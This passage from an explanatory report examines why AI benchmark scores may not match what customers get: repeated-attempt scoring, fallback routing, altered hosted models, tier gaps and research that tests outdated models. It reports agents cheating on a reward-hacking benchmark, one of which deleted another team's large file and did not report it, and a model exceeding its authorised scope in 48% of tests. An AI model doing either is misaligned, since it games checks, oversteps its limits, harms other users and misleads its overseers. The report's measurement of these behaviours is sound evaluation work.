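A model can also get very different scores from the same set of answers, depending on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, but a business that uses a model without checking its work cares more about the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the errors are independent, that chance is pᵏ. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

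*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured this kind of reliability on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

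The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the weakest of the five made at least one mistake in about one family in five, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, in about one in thirteen.

The differences were much larger among weaker models. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored at least 98.5% on the most lenient measure, which allowed four tries. On the strictest measure, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the lenient scores would have no reason to pay more for a better model.

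More reasoning effort would not fix most of these mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An accounts department that uses a model to read scanned invoices may therefore gain little from a higher effort setting, even if it greatly improves the model's mathematics.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But those five were older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the newer ones still failed on some of the same material. The exam also gave the models no tools, and a model that can enlarge part of an image might make fewer visual mistakes.

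The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a model is always right about most families and unreliable on a few, one customer may never see a mistake while another sees the same one every day. Neither customer can predict this from an average over all families, so each should repeat its own typical questions several times.

Consistency also matters on harder tasks. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 161 tasks in VIALS-AA three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 of them (64%) all three times. The firm found that models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent.

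### Requests that go to another model

A customer can select one model and receive some answers from another. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis labels its result for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback" and lists another result as *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The labels probably mean that another model could answer some test questions.

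If so, these scores describe the combination that customers actually buy, which is more useful to them than a score for the main model alone. But the share of requests that go to the weaker model can be very different for a particular customer. When a service sends a share r of requests elsewhere, the expected score is

(1 − r) × main model's score + r × weaker model's score.

Suppose the main model solves 90% of tasks and the weaker one 70%. If the safeguards divert 2% of a benchmark's requests to the weaker model, the combined score is 89.6%, so the routing barely changes the result. If they divert half the requests from a computer security firm, the service solves only 80% of that firm's tasks. This assumes that the diverted tasks are no harder than the rest, but even if that's true, the firm can't work out its own rate from the benchmark score. It would have to send its own requests and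 record which model answered, if the service reports that.

Safeguards can also be missing from a test. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it uses in production. The figure is useful evidence about the model's tendencies, but it may be much higher than the rate customers experienced.

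Faults can also send requests to the wrong servers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. Earlier benchmark scores for Sonnet 4 were still accurate for the model itself, but some customers were not getting that performance.

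### One open model on many companies' servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), any company can run the model and sell access to it. Each company chooses its own software and may change the model's answers by quantising the weights (storing them less precisely) to cut costs, fine-tuning the model, or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model's text.

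Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether nine such companies were really serving four of Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, meaning one model on one company's service, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, but the researchers told none of the companies about the audit before publishing it.)

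At the time, only Fireworks and Together disclosed using methods that can change a model's answers. Together disclosed quantisation and still passed, so a cheaper way of running a model doesn't have to make a noticeable difference.

Some of the differences were large. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also less varied: when prompted several times to continue a passage about a book, it kept giving the same publisher and year, while the original gave different ones. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so Perplexity may have used the right weights with a setting that reduces randomness.

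An endpoint's answers can differ from the original's without being worse. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found that an endpoint's distance from the original explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A customer whose endpoint fails the identity test should therefore measure its accuracy before deciding whether to leave.

The same uncertainty affects leaderboards, because some testers use hosting companies to run the models they score. If the host has altered the model, those changes may have caused a low score.

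The audit is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about these companies' services today. But the differences between hosts still matter enough that Artificial Analysis publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it updated in November 2026 to add the models GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open.

### How to check which model a service runs

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that two different models wrote them. Gao and colleagues instead compare many answers from each source. Someone with access to a trusted copy of the model can run the test as follows:

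1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the trusted copy, and ten from the service, with the same settings for length and randomness.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the average similarity between two trusted answers (*a*), between two answers from the service (*b*), and between one of each (*c*). The distance between the two sources is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.
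5. Mix all the answers together, relabel them at random as "trusted" or "service", and calculate the distance again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
6. Conclude that the sources differ if the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the distances from random labels.

Suppose two trusted answers match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 34%, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 26%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.12. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only four of 1,000 random relabellings give a distance of 0.12 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

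Gao and colleagues mostly used a variation on step 5, in which they drew fresh pairs of samples from the trusted model and measured how much the two samples in each pair differed. Random relabelling needs no extra answers, though it may detect slightly fewer real differences.

Running the test on the most expensive endpoint in the audit cost $0.14 for 250 answers to the Wikipedia prompts and $0.83 for a set of coding prompts. The test detected more altered endpoints with the coding and conversation prompts than with the Wikipedia prompts, so customers have good reason to use prompts from their own work.

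### What the test misses

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected lower precision and watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Since 16-bit storage is common and accepted, the researchers flagged a company in their audit only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions.

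In a trial with 13 models, the test detected every swap between model families. Within the Llama family, it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a dishonest company has a reason to sell a small model under the larger one's name. Repeating the test with new answers would raise the chance of catching the swap at least once to about 94%, but also raise the false alarm rate to almost 10%.

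Partial substitution is even harder to detect. If a service sends a random share r of requests to another model, the distance shrinks to r² of what full replacement would produce. At 10%, the distance is one hundredth as large, and the tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Routing by topic is easier to catch if the tester knows which topics to try, because prompts on those topics may all go to the other model. A company could also recognise a well-known set of test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Using private prompts from the customer's normal traffic makes this much harder.

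Other tests get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy. It then checks how the service's choice of words ranks among the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The method needs the trusted copy's probabilities, so a customer can't use it on a model that its maker keeps private.

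*DiFR* favours checks in which the service and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, the same model should give almost the same answer, so a substitute is much harder to hide. The service must cooperate by using the agreed seed.

In principle, a company could prove mathematically that it ran the right model. But Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce such a proof for a single prediction by an image model far smaller than any leading language model.

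Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. A customer of a reseller can use the maker's own service as the reference instead. A direct customer can save a set of answers on the day it runs its own accuracy test, then compare them with new answers each month. If the difference between them grows, something has changed and the accuracy test needs repeating. But this comparison can't show that the service ever matched the system behind the published score.

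## The distance between the leading models and those in common use

Even when a service runs the model it names, that model may be much weaker than the top-ranked one. The best models are expensive to run, so companies often limit who can use them.

### Which models customers can use

Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, comes with the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The free plan is not listed, so free users probably get a weaker model. Businesses can also buy access through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

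Meta AI's free model in July was Muse Spark 1.1, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* described as roughly second-tier in overall intelligence. It scored 51 on the Index as of 5 August, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 61 for Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

A paid subscription doesn't guarantee access to the top model either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 would soon require separate credits, and that Anthropic planned to restore it to subscriptions when capacity allowed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 later became the default for Max subscribers. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on the Index.

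People who paid for Fable 5 did not always get its answers. On two of Artificial Analysis's tests, 9% of the questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argued that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and what a developer can count on in practice.

Plans and prices show which models customers can use, but not which they choose. A subscriber may never change the default model, and a business may send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

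Usage figures would help, but they would depend on what the company counted. Suppose 90 free users each send one request a day and 10 subscribers each send 30 to the best model. The best model handles 77% of requests but serves only 10% of users. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but neither would show how much reasoning effort people chose, or whether a weaker model would have done the job as well. Company figures also miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

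### Scores and costs in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* and Artificial Analysis' *Meta* list each company's models with their Index scores and average cost per task:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 59 | $10.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 55 | $10.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 54 | $3.10 |
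| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum | 49 | $12.99 |
| Muse Wonder | Maximum | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximum | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Maximum | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | – | 7 | $0.53 |

Muse Ember scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder and costs about a fiftieth as much per task. It scores 29 points lower than Fable 5.2 at maximum effort and costs about 1/190 as much. A company with millions of simple requests would have good reason to choose Ember, but it couldn't cite Wonder's score as evidence of what its customers will get.

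A model's tier (its place in the company's range) is a poor guide to its cost per task. Sonnet 5.5 is a smaller model in the same range as Opus 5.5, yet at maximum effort it costs almost the same and scores four points lower. Fable 5.2 at low effort scores two points higher than Opus 5.5 at high effort and costs slightly less.

Customers who stay on old versions can lose even more. Claude 4.5 Haiku costs more per task than Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort and scores about a fifth as high. Even among the top models, moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 added 16 points.

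### How many months other models trail

A gap can be expressed in months by finding when a leading model first reached the weaker model's score. Both scores have to come from the same version of the test. Muse Spark 1.3, for example, scored 48 on version 4.3.2 of the Index (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*) and now scores 37 (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*).

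On the current version of the Index, Meta's best-scoring model, Muse Wonder, has 44 points, the same as Claude Opus 5, which led in early August. Meta was therefore at least three and a half months behind the lead in late November. The lag may be more than five months, because Fable 5 came out in June and was only one point behind Opus 5 in August.

Open-weight models showed a similar lag this summer. In June, Artificial Analysis named GLM-5.2 the leading open-weight model. It and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 53 points in mid-August, judging by figures from Willison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale to developers on 24 April, scored 55. The two open models were almost four months behind, or slightly more.

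Users' votes gave similar results in July. On Arena's ranking of AI agents, GLM-5.2 scored 6.62% above the average model, close to OpenAI's April model, GPT-5.5 (8.66%), but far behind the leader, Fable 5 (16.58%), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

By 2 September, GLM-5.3 had 60 points, one less than GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If its weights are public, as GLM-5.2's are, the open models had almost caught up with the summer's leaders. This may not have lasted, because Fable 5.2 raised the top score so much in November that a model a few months behind now trails by more points than it would have in August.

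Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models shrank during 2025, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost closed. This trend concerns only the best models from each country, so it is poor evidence about the cheaper models many customers use.

The best small models score surprisingly close to much larger ones. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In August it scored 52, one point less than both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Willison called it "truly astonishing". But Qwen's result is a poor guide to other small models. Meta's small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, scores 6, and the median for comparable models is 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*. A business that picked a small model because Qwen did well could end up with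 one that scores far lower.

### Cheating rates within one company's range

Models from the same company can also differ in how safely they behave. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to publish results from 17 benchmarks. The firm keeps the test tasks private so they stay out of models' training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

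*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

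The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Company | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
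| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A company that ran Flash but relied on Neon's result would expect cheating in about one run in 12, while Flash's rate on Gray Swan's tasks was nearly two in three. Flash is from an earlier generation, which may explain part of the difference. But Hydrogen is from the same generation as Neon and still cheated more than twice as often. The two OpenAI models had similar rates, as did the two from Anthropic, so models from the same company don't always differ this much.

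Flash's problems did not show in its capability scores. On 2 September it scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, two points below GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It cost $0.58 per task, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.23 for Opus 5. A buyer who looked only at capability and price would have thought it an excellent choice.

These rates are averages, so a customer's own rate will depend on how often its tasks offer a similar shortcut. Gray Swan has reports on 78 models but cheating rates for only 20, so many models have no result to cite.

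An update can also make a model guess more often. On a test of factual knowledge, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But of the questions it did not get right, it tried to answer 72.6% rather than declining to answer, up from 63.6%.

### Research that judges AI by weaker models

Users of the leading models face the opposite problem when they read research, because many published studies tested weaker models. In their audit *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor try to measure how much weaker those models were.

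Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and found 112,303 candidates, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model then selected the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured strength with Epoch AI's capability index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

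The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers that could be scored. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is about ten months of progress. Among the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or just over three months.

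Much of the difference between these medians may come from the audit's estimates of missing test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the usual delay between submission and publication. But researchers test models before they submit a paper, so the real test dates are probably earlier, when the best available model was weaker and the gap smaller.

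The median gap is 14.84 points if Gringras and Salahshoor assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume 365 days. The second figure is close to the result for papers with known dates, which suggests that 10.45 is too high. But papers that state their dates may not be typical. Medical papers state them far more often than coding papers (28% against 5%), and researchers who record the date may also be more careful to test a recent model. The true median is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points.

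Unclear model names add to the uncertainty. Under the audit's rules, the strongest model in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of those papers named such a model. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a 2023 version. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead inferred the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

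The direction of the finding is much more certain than its size. The median gap was positive and grew from year to year under every assumed delay. The same was true on two other capability scales.

### Age, tier and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts: the age of the tested model, its tier, and missing information about its settings. Age is how much earlier the tested model was released than the best model available at the time of the test.

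A paper has a tier gap if researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. For example, they may have chosen GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. The audit found 4,014 such papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points.

This figure depends on one release date and on the choice of index. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, released exactly 90 days apart according to the audit's data. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 makes the difference 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis's index, the median is zero. The gap also can't be negative on Epoch's index, because the audit includes only papers for which a stronger relative existed.

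The audit measures only whether researchers reported their settings, not how much those settings reduced performance. Of the 3,052 papers with readable full text and enough information about the model, only 36 reported every applicable setting. Some of the other researchers may have used excellent settings without reporting them.

The estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general also involves a correction. A language model classified the abstracts and put about 42% in this group. When Gringras and Salahshoor compared its labels with human ones, it had found about 75% of the general claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the specific ones. If the true share is *p*, such a classifier would flag

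0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 0.42 gives a *p* of about 53%. The audit's more detailed calculation gave nearly the same result. But people can disagree about what counts as a general claim, and using only one human coder's judgments would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The estimate also treats a general conclusion drawn from one weak model the same as one drawn from a dozen leading models, although the second may be well supported.

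Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models and found no clear difference. Their audit therefore gives no reason to dismiss critical studies as a group, although a particular one may well have used an outdated model.

### Why the same gap can be trivial or decisive

The importance of a gap depends on how hard the task is for the two models. Suppose a model's chance of success is

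1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)),

and that the weaker model has an ability of 0 and the stronger one an ability of 2. The same two models then get very different results on three tasks:

| Difficulty | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (easy for both) | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 (in between) | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 6 (too hard for both) | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The stronger model is worth paying for on the middle task, while on the hardest one neither model is much use.

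*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five coding models, all released by March 2026, were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on a coding benchmark but 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning. A software company might reasonably choose the cheapest of the five, but a research laboratory would need to compare their scientific reasoning first.

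Models with similar scores on a general index can also perform very differently on a particular task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended company network designed with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet in late September, GPT-6 Astra was only six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index.

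*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the products the public can use.

On easy tasks, the consequences of a mistake can matter more than the difference in success rates. In the example above, the weaker model fails 1.8% of the time on the easiest task and the stronger one about 0.25%. Someone who drafts emails with either model and reads them before sending may never notice the difference. A company that processes a million invoices without human checks would get about 18,000 errors from the weaker model and 2,500 from the stronger one.

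## When another system's result is sound evidence, and how much local testing is needed

A company that processes a million invoices can afford to test its own system, but a small clinic or town council often can't, so it relies on results from other places and sometimes from other systems. This can be reasonable, depending on how the test differs from the local use.

### Why buyers accept other systems' results

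Sellers know far more about their products than buyers do. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, asks AI vendors to fill in. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so buyers had little basis for comparing products. Several vendors saw the form mainly as a way to attract customers. Vendors may disclose more in private, because competitors can read the forms the coalition publishes.

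Public agencies often lack the expertise to fill these gaps. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on vendor-controlled systems, many agencies can't evaluate the software or negotiate effectively with large technology firms, and vendors cite trade secrets when asked about their algorithms and data. Agencies also get some AI features through subscriptions, donations or small purchases that never trigger a review.

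A buyer who pays for a test gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a good trial of an X-ray program costs £100,000 and would save each of 30 hospitals £20,000 by preventing a bad purchase. The trial is worth £600,000 to all 30, but no hospital gains by paying for it alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar argument about benchmark producers, who in its model capture only a fraction of a valid test's value and therefore invest too little in it. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model does not show how large the shortfall is.

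Officials also have a personal incentive to rely on rankings, because if a system fails, they can probably defend choosing NIST's top-ranked supplier more easily than relying on a small local trial. The evidence for this incentive is indirect. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often use outside certificates, such as ISO standards, as a shortcut when judging a vendor's general practices. No comparable certificates cover bias or how a model behaves.

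Buyers with technical staff can want more evidence than other buyers do. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in US research, policy and product development. A low benchmark score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score was not enough to make them deploy it, and product and policy teams often built their own tests. Anyone who has the resources to test locally would be sensible to use public scores to make a shortlist and local tests to choose from it.

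### When a result carries over

Proxy evidence is sound if the buyer runs the version that was tested, or if somebody has shown that the buyer's version performs about as well as the tested one on the same cases. The settings must also match, including the threshold, the hardware and the surrounding software. The local cases must resemble the test cases, or differ in known ways that the buyer can adjust for.

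Some differences between a test and the buyer's own use can only improve results. For example, a shorter watchlist of similar faces produces fewer false alerts at the same threshold. A buyer can therefore treat a result from a harder test as the minimum performance to expect, if the test is harder in every way that matters.

Readers often cannot even check which version of a product was tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse eye images. Only 27% of the studies reported which version they had tested, and only 8% compared two or more products directly.

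### What generic drugs show about justified shortcuts

Medicine has a well-established way of relying on another product's evidence. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. It has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same active ingredient into the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) describes the usual study:

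1. At least 12 healthy volunteers take both products in random order, with enough time between doses for the drug to leave the body.
2. Researchers take repeated blood samples and measure the peak concentration of the drug and the total exposure over time.
3. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, using geometric means.
4. The generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%.

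A generic with a ratio of 95% passes if the interval is 88% to 103%, but fails if it is 78% to 116%, because the result is then too uncertain. The company must therefore prove that the products are similar, and a study too small to detect a difference doesn't count as proof.

The shortcut works because the body responds to the drug in the blood, whichever tablet it came from. The FDA also considers healthy volunteers adequate in most cases, since the study only needs to detect differences between the tablets. But it limits how far a result can be generalized. For some complex formulations, testing on an empty stomach doesn't show well enough what happens after a meal, so the company has to test under both conditions.

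The FDA learned about another limit from the antidepressant bupropion. It approved five generic versions of the 300 mg extended-release tablet Wellbutrin XL based on studies of the 150 mg tablets. An FDA document, *TE review*, explains that nobody studied the higher dose because of the risk of seizures. After one of the generics went on sale in late 2006, patients who had switched to it began reporting that it worked less well.

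The FDA eventually paid for a study of the 300 mg tablets in 24 volunteers, and the 2012 results showed that this generic, Budeprion XL, did not release the drug at the same rate or to the same extent as the original. The agency then asked the other four manufacturers to test their own 300 mg tablets. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that three passed and one failed. Two of the five products had therefore been sold for years based on an incorrect extrapolation.

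Software has no single measurement that, like a drug's concentration in the blood, largely determines whether it will work. Two versions of a program can have the same average accuracy but miss different patients. Testing on easy cases, like testing a drug in healthy volunteers, may also miss differences that appear only with blurred images or unusual patients. A 20% margin would also be far too generous, because a program that catches 90% of cancers could be replaced by one that catches 80% as many, or only 72%.

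But software is easier to compare than drugs in one respect. A tester can run both versions on the same cases, as researchers did with the two versions of the Epic sepsis model, and look at every case where they disagree. If every output matches on a large and varied set of local cases, the old evidence almost certainly applies to the new version.

### Adjusting for different patients

When the software is the same but the patients are different, a buyer can sometimes calculate what the published result implies locally. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a formal theory of when such calculations are legitimate for the effects of treatments. They complain that researchers usually list "threats", reasons a result might not apply elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction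 model for use in a new target population*, work out similar conditions for the accuracy of prediction models.

Suppose an eye-screening program gives the wrong answer for 4% of patients under 60 and 12% of older patients. In the published test, 75% of the patients were under 60, so the overall error rate was

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%.

At a clinic where only 25% of patients are under 60, the expected rate is

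0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12% = 10%.

The clinic needs to know only its patients' ages, not which of them are ill. Steingrimsson and colleagues use the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic, like age, that is associated with the size of a model's errors. If the distribution of such a characteristic differs between the two places, the published accuracy can be wrong for the new one, even though the program handles each kind of patient the same way in both.

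This calculation works only if the error rate within each age group is the same at the clinic as in the test, and the test included every kind of patient the clinic sees. If the clinic treats children and the test had none, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

Reweighting also makes a test less precise. Here each older patient in the test counts three times (75% ÷ 25%) and each younger one counts a third of a time (25% ÷ 75%). If the test had 1,000 patients, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,333. The result is then about as precise as one from 429 patients (1,000² / 2,333) drawn from the clinic's own population.

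When there are many characteristics, researchers estimate the weights from data on both populations. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) does this to estimate how well a lung cancer model built with data from a US screening trial would perform among all Americans eligible for screening. The method combines the weights with a separate model of the errors, and can give the right answer even if one of the two is wrong.

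Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can make the estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying a Los Angeles treatment trial to New York. If New Yorkers are older and age affects how people respond, the researcher should reweight by age. But suppose the researcher recorded only language skills, which are correlated with age but don't affect the response. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn the skills younger, the original result already applies, and reweighting would make it less accurate. Data on language skills alone can't show whether New Yorkers are older or learn the skills younger, so the researcher has to know why the populations differ.

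### How many cases a test needs

A buyer who can't justify applying another system's result to the system they are considering has to test that system locally. The size of the test depends on how rare the errors are and how small a change the buyer wants to detect.

Suppose a police force wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by trigger a false alert. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false alerts in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. A force that sees none in 3,000 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the rate. To confirm the rate of 1 in 57,000 that the laboratory's results implied for Essex Police, a force would need about 171,000 people to pass without a false alert.

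A good system can fail such a test by chance. A system with a true false-alert rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alert in 3,000 trials. After one false alert, the force would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. The trials must also be independent, so 300 volunteers who each walk past ten times provide weaker evidence than 3,000 different people.

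Checking for missed cases takes more work, because only ill patients are informative. Suppose a program had a sensitivity of 90% elsewhere and a hospital wants to show that it has not fallen by 5 percentage points or more. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing a program that has fallen that far, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that still has 90%. The usual approximation gives

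(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 223 ill patients.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 22,300 people to find 223 who do. Detecting smaller falls takes far more:

| Fall to rule out | Ill patients needed | People tested at 10% prevalence | People tested at 1% prevalence |
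|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 56 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 5 points | 223 | 2,230 | 22,300 |
| 3 points | 619 | 6,190 | 61,900 |
| 2 points | 1,392 | 13,920 | 139,200 |

These figures apply when the original 90% is known exactly. If a hospital compares an old version with a new one on separate patients, it needs about 445 ill patients for each version, or 890 in total. If it runs both versions on the same patients, and the versions disagree on 6% of them, it needs only about 149 ill patients. The reduction depends on how often the versions disagree. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, 47 of 200 interval cancers moved into or out of the top score. At that rate, the hospital would need about 580 ill patients.

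The same arithmetic applies when a company wants to switch from an expensive language model to a cheaper one. If the two models disagree as rarely as in this example, the company can compare them on the same 149 typical tasks in an afternoon, and most of the cost will be in checking the answers.

### What a small buyer can do

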